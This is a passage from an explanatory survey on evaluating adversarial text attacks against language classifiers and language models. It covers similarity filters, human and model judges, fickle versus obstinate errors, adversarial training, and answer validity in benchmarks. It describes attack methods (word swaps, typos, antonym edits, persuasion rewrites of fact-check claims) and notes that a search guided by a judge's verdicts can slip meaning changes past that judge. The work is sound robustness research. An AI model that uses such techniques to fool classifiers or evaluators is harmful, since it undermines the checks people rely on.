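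Using the same scores to choose an attack's edits and to evaluate them makes the results look better than they are. The LBA attack by Guo and colleagues chooses edits by a weighted sum of four scores: how few words have changed, how similar the two texts are according to a sentence encoder, whether a grammar checker finds new errors, and how predictable the wording is to a language model. Guo and colleagues then report the same four scores as evidence that LBA produces better texts than other attacks. In one text they present as an example of superior similarity and fluency, LBA changed a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks".

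### What the common filters measure

The simplest filter is edit distance, which Eger and colleagues also used to score retyped sentences. A related score, chrF, compares the runs of one to six characters that the two texts contain, usually ignoring spaces. It averages two shares over the six lengths: the precision P, the share of the edited text's runs that also occur in the original, and the recall R, the share of the original's runs that survive. The usual version gives recall more weight:

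chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

For example, "beautiful" and "beuatiful" share all nine letters, five of their eight adjacent pairs, three of their seven triples and none of their four six-letter runs. Averaging the shared fractions for lengths one through six gives a score of 43 out of 100.

Both measures can prefer a harmful edit to a harmless one. The table compares two edits of "The film is now worth seeing".

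| Edited sentence | Sentiment | Edit distance | chrF | Language errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is not worth seeing | Reversed | 1 | 82 | None |
| The film is now wotrh seeing | Unchanged | 2 | 79 | One |

LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used, combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. In half of TextFooler's texts, it found more errors after editing than before, so it does catch clumsy substitutions. But it only tests whether a text is well formed, so it flags any typo and misses a fluent sentence that says the opposite of the original.

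Embeddings, such as the vectors that TextFooler compares by their cosine, are meant to capture the meaning of words or whole sentences instead of their spelling. A filter that compares them can accept "movie" for "film", though the two words share few letters. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which both TextFooler and LBA use, has a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that embedding scores broadly matched readers' views of which attacks preserved a text's content. One attack's poor paraphrases got high scores from BLEU, which is based on shared sequences of words.

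Word embeddings can make opposites look as similar as true synonyms. The vectors come from the contexts in which words appear, and *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains that "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts. TextFooler uses vectors adjusted to push opposites apart, but its filters still let "baffling" replace "riveting".

Whole sentences have the same problem. An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) is a long sentence saying that extra funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the cosine to 0.98, so any cut-off that accepts the harmless edit will also accept the negation. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other edits that barely change the wording but that a cut-off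 should reject, such as swapping subject and object or attaching an adjective to a different noun.

A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that an edit preserves meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, split words and made other small changes to exam questions for language models. The original and edited questions had an average cosine of 0.962, which they took as evidence that the edits preserve meaning. In the funding example, a sentence scored higher than this after a negation, although that score came from a different encoder and so isn't directly comparable.

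### A comparison with readers of French

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) tested how well automatic scores match human judgement. They studied attacks on translation programs, where there is no label to preserve. They required an edit to preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy that of its translation. Without the first requirement, an attacker could change "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" and count the correct new translation as an error.

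To put this into numbers, let s be the similarity between the original and edited source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let t be the similarity between a human reference translation and the program's translation of the original, and t′ the same for its translation of the edited sentence. The relative loss in the translation is

d = (t − t′) / t

or zero if the translation got no worse. The success score is s + d, and an attack succeeds if this is more than 1, which means that the translation has lost more than the source. If an edit removes a tenth of the source's meaning and the translation faithfully loses a tenth too, the score is exactly 1 and the program has done nothing wrong.

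In one successful attack, typos in three words of a French sentence about lawsuits reduced the program's output to the two words "de plus". The source similarity was 0.81 and the relative loss was 0.84, which add up to a success score of 1.65.

People can supply the similarity ratings, and Michel and colleagues wrote a six-level scale for them:

| Rating | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
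| 0 | Completely different meaning, or one sentence is meaningless |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning |
| 2 | Some key information differs |
| 3 | Same key information, different details |
| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, but some unnatural expressions |
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed |

French speakers used this scale to rate 900 pairs of original and edited sentences. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The attack had replaced one to three words in each sentence. In 300 pairs, the replacement could be any word. In another 300, it had to be one of the ten words with vectors nearest to the original word's, and in the rest it had to be a misspelling, usually made by swapping two inner letters.

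Over all 900 pairs, chrF had a correlation of 0.586 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. METEOR, a word-based score that recognises some synonyms, reached 0.440, and BLEU reached 0.415. But chrF's correlation depended heavily on the kind of edit, as the table shows. The table also gives chrF's scores for three-word attacks on one French-to-English program.

| Replacement allowed | chrF's correlation with readers | Source similarity (s) | Loss in translation (d) | Success score |
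|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.599 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.606 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Swapped letters | 0.383 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Letter swaps were the only edits that consistently scored above 1 across the programs and languages tested, but chrF matches readers' ratings least well for these edits. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.383 for letter swaps, so it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in them (0.383 squared), compared with about 37% for nearest-word replacements. With 300 pairs of each kind, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

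The rating scale may be part of the explanation. A sentence with a readable typo keeps its meaning but is not well formed, so most such pairs probably belong at level 4. If readers gave nearly all of them the same rating, no score could correlate highly with the small differences that remained. Michel and colleagues also did not tell the raters how to treat typos.

But chrF also has a weakness here, because it measures how much of the sentence a typo changes, not whether people can read the word. "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("It was in July 1969") became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which is easy to read but scored only 54. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% scored above 78. A filter with a cut-off of 78 would reject this sentence because it is short, but accept the same two typos in a long one. It would also accept "The film is not worth seeing" as a version of "The film is now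 worth seeing". The word-based scores were even worse for typos, with correlations of 0.319 for METEOR and 0.274 for BLEU, because they generally treat a misspelled word as missing.

A chrF score can therefore be used to limit how much of a text an attack misspells, but readers still have to judge whether the typos are harmless. The score is more useful for word swaps, but even there it doesn't explain most of the variation in readers' ratings.

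### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a language model the same questions they would ask a reader. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, did this for adversarial text with an early version of ChatGPT. Three English teachers and ChatGPT rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether news headlines altered by three word-level attacks had kept their meaning, with 100 headlines for each attack.

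| Attack | Teachers' average | ChatGPT's average |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT gave higher scores than the teachers, but it also rated BAE well above PWWS and TextFooler. It rated PWWS clearly above TextFooler, whereas the teachers found no difference in how well the two preserved meaning. It gave pairs of identical headlines a perfect 5, so it seems to have followed the instructions.

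A model can match people's average ratings without matching their ratings of individual texts. In the same study, the teachers and another OpenAI model rated 400 short stories. Both preferred the stories written by people, but the correlation between their ratings of individual stories was 0.12 to 0.43, depending on which quality they rated. A researcher comparing two attacks may need only the averages, but filtering edits requires an accurate judgment of each one.

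Guo and colleagues write that recent studies have shown that GPT-4o's evaluations correlate well with human judgement, but they cite none. Chiang and Lee's experiment supports a similar claim for adversarial text, though with an older model. Guo and colleagues' own results also give some support. On long film reviews, GPT-4o's accuracy was 61% for the worst attack and 89% to 92% for the other four, while the volunteers' accuracy was 64% for the worst and 87% to 91% for the others. But the attacks were allowed more attempts when they made the volunteers' texts, so GPT-4o and the volunteers read different texts. Similar averages are again weak evidence of agreement on individual reviews.

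GPT-4o's answers also depended on the question it was given. It assigned the original label to 87% of the news items that LBA had altered, but rated only 16% of them as fully understood.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-4o more directly, though on paraphrases rather than attacks. On a five-point scale, its rating matched the rounded average of three experts for 83% of the paraphrases. About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, however, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. The correlation between GPT-4o's ranking of the paraphrases and the experts' ranking was 0.447. GPT-4o had also written the paraphrases it was rating.

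Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether exam questions still had the same answer after edits that added typos, split or merged words, or deleted function words. It rejected only 5 of 2,400 edited questions. Three experts did the same check on a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time.

GPT-5 judged 99.8% of the edits harmless, but it disagreed with the experts on 6% of the edits in their sample. If it rejected edits as rarely in that sample, nearly all the disagreements must be over edits that it accepted and the experts rejected, so the experts would put the share of harmless edits nearer 94%. The experts agreed with one another 89.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.714. On a yes-or-no question, that combination implies that they rejected about a quarter of the edits, which conflicts with both the 99.8% and the 94%. The kappa may cover more than the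 yes-or-no answers, but as reported, the results don't show how well GPT-5 recognises a damaged question.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) gives clearer evidence. Its attacks reword a question so that a language model gives an answer the source document does not support. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accepts a rewording only if the original and reworded questions imply each other. This test is stricter than a similarity score, but too slow to run on every candidate in attacks that generate thousands. Those attacks use a cosine-similarity cut-off during the search, and the judge checks only the final text.

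Two people applied the judge's rules to 150 examples. Kappa was 0.680 between the judge and one person, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. By this measure, the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the sample was random, and the judge is probably wrong more often on successful attacks, because an attack succeeded only if the judge approved it. One attack also used the judge's verdict on every attempt to guide its search, with a heavy penalty for rejections. Over many attempts, such a search can find rewordings that change the question in ways the judge misses.

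### Errors that the judge shares with the target

Model judges have practical advantages. Chiang and Lee paid a teacher $140 to rate 200 stories, while the best model they could query automatically rated them for under $5. The human ratings took over a week to collect, and the model's took a few hours. Rewording the instructions changed the model's average ratings by less than a quarter of a point. Other researchers can repeat the evaluation exactly, at least until the company changes or withdraws the model.

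A judge's consistency doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the model under attack. In the extreme case, one model is both target and judge. If it judges by labeling the text, it will reject every successful attack, because an attack succeeds only when it changes that model's label. Using a different model as the judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. LBA fooled a version of GPT-4o on 72% of short reviews. So when LBA alters a review to fool BERT and GPT-4o's label also differs from the original, the edit may have changed the sentiment, or it may only have fooled GPT-4o too. In the second case, the attack looks less valid than it is.

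A judge that compares two texts can err the other way, by overlooking a small change in meaning and counting the target's correct new answer as an error. The judge Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also one of the models that Sharma and colleagues attacked. They found that it judged its own answers about as reliably as those of another model, which is evidence that it did not favour its own answers. That check doesn't rule out the possibility that the same rewording misleads Gemini both when it answers the question and when it compares the two versions.

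### Text that models can read and people cannot

A language model may be too good at reading typos to stand in for a human reader. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of each word, including the first and last, in recent news passages. One passage began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". When they asked GPT-4 to restore the text, it removed 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled and original versions.

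GPT-4 could also answer questions about the scrambled passages. Cao and colleagues measured how much more accurate it was than when random letters replaced the words, and the gain with scrambled passages was 87.8% of the gain with the original ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a current judge may well be able to read even more badly damaged text.

Cao and colleagues say that such text is often hard for people to read, but they didn't test this on people. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* compared university students with Gemini 3.1 Pro on text that a model had compressed into abbreviations, symbols and fragments of several languages. Both answered three multiple-choice questions about each of ten passages. The students' accuracy fell when they read the compressed versions, while Gemini's remained high. The sample was small and the text contained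 no typos, but the result shows that a model's correct answers don't prove that people can read the same text.

Scrambled words usually contain enough information to identify the original. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) found that few English words become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is ignored. Those that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in contexts different enough to tell them apart easily. People have the same information but can't always use it. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), language models rebuild scrambled words mainly from the form of the word, while people shift between form and context.

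A judge that repairs typos automatically could also miss typos that change the meaning. If it reads "a griping thriller" as "a gripping thriller", it will score the meaning as preserved, even for readers who read "griping" as written. Lookalike characters can cause the opposite error, since GPT-3 often failed on words that people had marked as legible. For such text, a legibility model trained on readers' answers is a better substitute for readers than a general language model.

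### When a calibrated judge is enough

A judge doesn't have to be perfect if researchers know how often it is wrong. Suppose people label a sample of the edits, and the judge accepts a share a of those that people accept and a share b of those that people reject. If it accepts a share q of all the edits, the share that people would accept is approximately

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

For example, a judge might accept 98% of good edits and 40% of bad ones. If it accepts 90% of an attack's output, the corrected share of good edits is (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40), or about 86%.

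The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of b, and that estimate is imprecise when the sample contains few harmful edits. If the 40% comes from 4 out of 10 harmful edits, the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 69%, and the corrected figure anywhere from 90% down to 73%. Mild typos tend to produce samples with hundreds of harmless edits and only a handful of harmful ones, which leaves b almost unknown. Adding deliberately damaged texts can help, but they may be easier to spot than the harmful edits an attack produces.

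*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a different check. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator each agree with the remaining annotators. If the model does at least as well for half or more of the annotators, allowing for its lower cost, researchers have a statistical argument for using it in place of human annotators. But a model can pass such a test on ordinary text and still fail on text chosen by an attack.

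The human-labelled sample therefore has to consist of successful edits from the same attack, target model and kind of text as the full set. The judge should be a different model from the target, and the attack should not have used the judge's verdicts during its search. If a new target forces the attack to make heavier edits, the old calibration no longer applies.

Under those conditions, a calibrated judge is good enough to estimate how often synonym swaps or rewordings preserve the answer, especially when the attack's effect is large. If an attack lowers a model's accuracy by 40 points, an error of five percentage points in the share of valid edits changes the result by two points. The case for using a judge is weaker when the question is whether people can read misspelled text, because the judge's ability to read it differs from theirs. Researchers would need readers' answers at every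 level of misspelling they want to cover, since a judge that matches people's answers on sentences with one typo may also be able to read heavily misspelled sentences that people can't.

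## Small edits that should change the answer

The attacks described so far look for edits that change a model's answer. A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when an edit has changed the true label. Training a model to ignore small edits may also teach it to ignore the ones that matter.

### Two ways to be wrong

Let x be a text that the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x), and let x′ be an edited version. Chen, Ji and Evans call the model's error on x′ fickle if

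f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x)

and obstinate if

f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

A fickle error is the usual kind of adversarial example. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a short review on which BERT makes both errors after a one-word change.

| Review | True label | BERT's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller | Negative | Negative | Correct |
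| creepy but lastly unsatisfying thriller | Negative | Positive | Fickle error |
| creepy but ultimately satisfying thriller | Positive | Negative | Obstinate error |

A test that gives the edited text its original label will score the last row wrongly. It will mark BERT's answer, "negative", as correct, and if BERT had answered "positive", it would have counted that as a successful attack.

### Constant answers and correct answers

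Researchers define robustness in two ways, which Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare. Let B(x) be all the texts within some set distance of x, such as every text that differs from it by at most one word. A model is robust at x in the first sense if its prediction is constant:

f(z) = O(x) for every z in B(x)

It is robust in the second sense if its prediction is correct:

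f(z) = O(z) for every z in B(x)

If every text z in B(x) has the same true label as x, so that O(z) = O(x), the two conditions are identical. If any text z in B(x) has a different true label, no model can meet both conditions, because they require different answers for z. A perfect classifier gives z its true label, so it fails the first condition.

Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case in which the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the label depends on whether a chosen group of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any digit in the group reverses the label, so a perfect classifier fails the constant-prediction test on every input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) covers the case where the distance grows until B(x) contains every possible input. The best classifier under the first definition then gives the same answer to everything,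 while the best one under the second is always right.

Changing one word of a text can change its true label, as in the thriller review, and so can changing one letter, as when "now" becomes "not". If B(x) contained every one-word edit, a perfect sentiment classifier would look fragile on most short reviews.

Researchers often use the first definition anyway because it is much easier to test. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) explains that the first requires only the label of the original text, whereas the second requires the true label of every text in B(x). One compromise is to restrict B(x) to edits that should be harmless. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) does this with a list of permitted replacements for each word, chosen so that the edited text is likely to keep its label. Proving that the model's answer stays the same under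 all these replacements does not prove that the answer is always correct, because the list may contain bad synonyms that change the true label.

### The trade-off in images

Tramèr and colleagues show why making a model keep its answer within a fixed distance of an image cannot prevent both errors. Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is 5 units from image x, while another image 8 units away still shows the same object as x. A model that keeps its answer up to 4 units from x may wrongly change it for the image at 8, while a model that keeps its answer up to 8 units away will wrongly keep it for the image at 5.

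The researchers tested this on small pictures of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar picture of a different digit and used it to alter the original as little as possible. In one version, the program could change a few pixels by any amount, and in another it could change every pixel by up to 30% or 40% of the brightness range. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 pictures each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture chose the same new digit.

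| Alteration | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Up to 30% of brightness, by program | 21% |
| Up to 30% of brightness, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 40% of brightness, by program | 37% |
| Up to 40% of brightness, by hand | 88% |

Models designed to resist small changes did worse than an ordinary model on pictures that people had relabelled. When the program had changed a few pixels, the ordinary model gave the new label 80% of the time, and five resistant models gave it 27% to 58% of the time. With brightness changes of up to 40%, the ordinary model's rate was 51% and the resistant models' rates were 8% to 27%. Some of the resistant models were built for other kinds of change, but the ordinary model did better with no protection.

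One model had a mathematical proof that it would be at least 87% accurate under any brightness change of up to 40%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct after every such change. On the 100 pictures that the program had altered within this limit, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would score about the same against people's labels, since people saw a new digit in 37 of the pictures. On the hand-altered pictures, the model agreed with people 12% of the time.

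Even models trained to resist much smaller brightness changes were more likely than the ordinary model to keep their answer when an edit should have changed it. The experiment covers only digits, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because no other image task had models with strong resistance to these changes.

### The trade-off in text

Chen, Ji and Evans looked for the same trade-off in two language tasks, entailment and deciding whether two questions on Quora ask the same thing. They measured fickleness with a synonym attack and obstinacy with an attack that replaces one word with its antonym. In one pair of matching questions, the antonym attack changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?". BERT still classified the questions as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

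They then trained BERT in several ways. SAFER, an existing method, randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms throughout training. A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data. Their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both synonyms and antonyms. In its better version, it adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

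max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

Here s is x with synonyms swapped in, a is x with an antonym swapped in, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The penalty is zero only when a is farther from x than s is, by at least the margin m.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT, so lower figures are better.

| Training | Entailment: synonyms | Entailment: antonyms | Questions: synonyms | Questions: antonyms |
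|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much less fickle but somewhat more obstinate. A2T reduced fickleness without increasing obstinacy, and on the Quora questions it reduced obstinacy too. In another test, which added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, SAFER increased obstinacy on the Quora questions but had no significant effect on entailment. So the trade-off in text seems to depend on the training method and the task. Balanced training reduced both errors, though it protected against synonyms less well than SAFER.

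These experiments have the opposite problem from synonym attacks. Chen, Ji and Evans assume that an antonym changes the true label, but they did not have readers check. When the label stays the same, a model that keeps its answer is right, but they count it as wrong. Their obstinacy rates are therefore probably too high.

Contrast sets avoid most of this uncertainty. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to a dataset's test items that would usually change the correct answer. These experts were often the people who had built the dataset, and they did not target any particular model. In one film review, they changed "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious" and turned a failure to connect with the audience into "a deep connection". Most edits took one to three minutes.

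BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on 488 edited film reviews. It got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews. To check whether the edited reviews were harder or mislabelled, researchers who had not written the edits labelled a sample. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, the researchers' score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so the models' loss there may partly reflect harder questions.

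Wang and colleagues used contrast sets to test FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that slightly shifts the vectors representing the words. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews altered by TextFooler from 88.7% to 91.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the contrast set from 89.8% to 87.7%. The pattern was the same for entailment and for a second model, RoBERTa, though the losses on contrast sets were only 0.4 to 2.1 points. Ordinary BERT scored 5.6 points higher in this study than in Gardner and colleagues', so other details of training can matter more than FreeLB did.

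Newer models make both errors too. *perturber* (2026) describes science questions with edits that look accidental. Swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers, but accuracy stayed almost the same because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six language models for obstinacy, which here means solving the original problem after the wording has changed. They gave the models 50 programming problems with key words reversed, such as "min" for "max", and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems. A program that still passed had apparently solved the original problem. Only 54% of the programs failed, which the researchers count as adapting to the change.

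That figure is rough because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem, and the models already failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models tested, made the edits, so some edits may not have changed the task. The prompts also kept the original function name, which could suggest that the edited word was a mistake. When the researchers hid the name, the median pass rate on the old tests fell from 46% to 34%.

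### Training on edits with the wrong label

Adversarial training normally keeps the original label on an edited text, which is wrong if the edit changed the correct label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" in a positive review. Training on the edited review as "positive" weakens the link between "terribly" and a bad review. Because the two versions are mostly the same, the model can fit both by giving less weight to the words that differ, which can produce obstinate errors.

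Dyrmishi and colleagues had readers label word-level edits and found that such mistakes are not rare. SAFER may have the same problem, because Chen, Ji and Evans chose its synonyms by how similar their word vectors were, without the adjustment that TextFooler uses to push opposites apart. Their results don't show whether BERT became more likely to keep its answer when an edit should have changed it because some training labels were wrong or because it had become less sensitive to individual words in general.

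One reply is that a few wrong labels do little harm. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) reports that text classifiers can withstand even extreme numbers of randomly changed labels if they include a component that models the errors. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) found that methods for handling wrong labels did not always help BERT and sometimes made it worse. BERT may cope well without them, or the methods may just be poor.

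Morris and colleagues tested adversarial training by adding either 7,382 edits from TextFooler or 825 from their stricter version to 9,595 short film reviews. Training on TextFooler's edits slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on normal reviews, while training on the stricter edits slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed how well BERT resisted attacks. If a tenth of TextFooler's edits had the wrong label, they would make up only about 4% of the combined training data, so a small effect is unsurprising. The two sets also differed greatly in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bad labels.

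*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) also supports the reply. It discusses a method that shifts the vector of every word in a review, which may sometimes reverse the true label. The method still came close to the best accuracy of its time on IMDB reviews.

But wrong labels from an attack are not random. An attack may well concentrate them on the words that change a classifier's answer. Suppose "terrible" appears in 100 training reviews, 95 of them negative. Randomly changing a few labels elsewhere in the data will hardly affect that pattern. If an attack adds the word to 30 positive reviews and they keep their positive labels, the share of negative reviews among those containing "terrible" falls from 95% to 73%.

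Ordinary test sets are also poorly suited to detecting the harm, since they contain few pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Training with FreeLB improved results on TextFooler's edits but worsened them on contrast sets.

Training on small edits with correct labels can make a model more sensitive to meaning. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports results for entailment problems that people had edited to change the answer. A model trained on 8,300 unedited problems got 55.4% of the edited ones right. When trained on the same number of problems, most of them edited and given their new labels, it got 67.1% right, compared with 64.3% after training on 500,000 unedited problems. On unedited problems, the model trained mostly on edits got 73.5% right, compared with 77.8% for the one trained on 8,300 unedited problems.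 Some of the gain may come from learning the editors' style, because the training and test edits came from the same project.

None of these experiments trains one model on the edited texts with their old labels and another on the same texts with labels from readers, then compares the two on a contrast set. This comparison would measure the harm directly. At ten seconds per review, one person could label all 7,382 of TextFooler's edits in about 20 hours.

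## Checking that the correct answer survives in tests of language models

A sentiment classifier picks one of two labels, and a review usually expresses its opinion more than once. Tests of language models include open questions, factual claims to check and mathematics problems. The correct answer is then a name, a verdict or a number, and it often depends on details that appear only once. If an answer depends on ten details and an edit leaves each one intact 99% of the time, the answer survives only about 90% of the time.

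An edit can change a question's answer, leave it with no answer, or give it several. The expected answer to "Which river did Caesar cross in 49 BC?" is the Rubicon. Changing the year to 55 BC makes the answer the Rhine. Changing it to 149 BC makes the question unanswerable, because Caesar was born around 100 BC. Deleting the year makes the question ambiguous, since he crossed both rivers and the Thames as well. If testers reuse the original answer, they will score "the Rubicon" as the only correct answer in all three cases. This error can be harder to notice in a multiple-choice test, because the Rubicon may be the only one of these rivers among the options.

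### Two early checks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, required human approval for most items in their test, usually called AdvGLUE. They attacked five standard language tasks, including classifying film reviews, judging entailment and spotting duplicate questions. Software first discarded edits that failed to fool all three target models, as well as word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five Mechanical Turk workers then labelled each remaining text, and an edit stayed in the test only if at least four of them chose the original label.

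The paper's detailed figures show that software removed most of the generated examples before anyone read them, although its abstract attributes the loss of around 90% to changed meanings and misled annotators. For film reviews, 61.5% of the edits from five attacks did not fool all three models and 16.0% changed too many words. The workers disagreed on another 8.1% and agreed on a different label for 3.9%, which left 10.4%. They therefore rejected about half of what they read.

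The table shows the share of edits that passed among those that workers read. The last column estimates the share of unedited texts that would pass the same vote. The estimate is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p), where p is one worker's accuracy on unedited texts, and it assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

| Task | TextBugger (typos) | TextFooler (word swaps) | All five attacks | Unedited texts (estimate) |
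|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 37% | 47% | 91% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 65% | 22% | 29% | 75% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 74% | 43% | 42% | 85% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 46% | 25% | 30% | 85% |
| Duplicate questions | 55% | 29% | 32% | 86% |

Typos passed about twice as often as TextFooler's word swaps. In film reviews and entailment, their pass rate was within about 13 points of the estimate for unedited texts. The typos may do even less damage than this gap suggests, because texts that fool three models at once may have been hard to label before the edit. Some odd edits also passed the vote. One question in the test asks which strangers have "infected" your life the most, where the original had "influenced".

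*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that first appeared as PromptBench, attacks the instructions given to a model instead of the individual items. One instruction applies to a whole set of questions, so a single bad edit can spoil them all. Five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable. Seeing both versions probably made them lenient. For example, they accepted a change from "Resolve the following mathematical question" to "Resolve the following mathematical answer".

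Across all models and tasks, word swaps in the instructions lowered scores by about a third and typos by about a fifth. If the volunteers' verdicts held for word swaps, 15% of the swaps would be unacceptable. Even if each of those reduced the score to zero, they would account for less than half of the loss. But GPT-4, the strongest model tested, lost only 8% on average, so unacceptable instructions could in principle account for all of its loss. These models are now obsolete, as are those Wang and colleagues tested, but the same problem affects any strong model.

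### Edited passages

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used edits made by people. Many reading tests use passages from Wikipedia, so the researchers replaced each passage with a later revision of the same paragraph. A program kept a question if the expected answer still appeared somewhere in the new text. This is a weak safeguard. If an editor corrects the year of a battle from 1964 to 1965, "1964" may still appear in another sentence, and the program would keep the question with the wrong answer.

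The researchers therefore had people check 210 cases in which at least one older model, such as BERT, had answered correctly from the original passage but failed on the revision. Two annotators answered each question from the revised passage alone, and could leave the answer blank if they thought the question had none. A third annotator settled disagreements. By this test, 86% of the cases were valid. Agreement between the first two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.77.

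This is a good design because the annotators had to find the answer themselves, without relying on the original. It also covered the apparent failures, where invalid items are most likely to be found. However, it had no control in which people answered from the unedited passage, so some of the other 14% may be questions that people would have missed there too.

That 14% matters when the models are strong. On the full revised tests, most of the models that Wu and colleagues tried lost only about 1% of their score. They then built a harder set from questions the older models had got wrong. On the version that included unanswerable questions, GPT-4o fell five points, from 80.1% to 75.1%. If about 14% of the harder set was also invalid, those questions could explain the whole loss, though GPT-4o may have matched the expected answer on many of them.

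Some failures on the harder set are clearly model errors. For example, the correct answer to a question about which chief executive of Goldman Sachs attended the University of Chicago is Jon Corzine. The revised passage still names him but adds other graduates, including a former chief operating officer of the same bank. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to the chief operating officer, although the passage does not identify him as a chief executive.

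### Reworded claims

Fact-checking systems label a claim true or false, usually after finding evidence. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model rewrite claims using 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. Each rewrite had to keep the claim's verdict, but not its full meaning.

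A trained annotator judged 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each technique, as true, false or "not enough info", using the evidence but without seeing the original claim. The researchers dropped the eight techniques that kept the verdict in 80% of claims or fewer. Appeals to fear kept it least often, in 6.67% of claims. The 15 remaining techniques kept the verdict in 90.22% of claims, reversed it in 1.56% and made 8.22% impossible to verify.

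Hiding the original from annotators and allowing a "not enough info" verdict are both strengths. But with only 30 claims per technique, a single claim could decide whether a technique was kept. Name-calling stayed in with 25 claims out of 30, and appeals to urgency dropped out with 24. The 90.22% is probably slightly too high, because the same judgments were also used to choose which techniques to keep. Each claim had only one annotator, so there is no measure of agreement.

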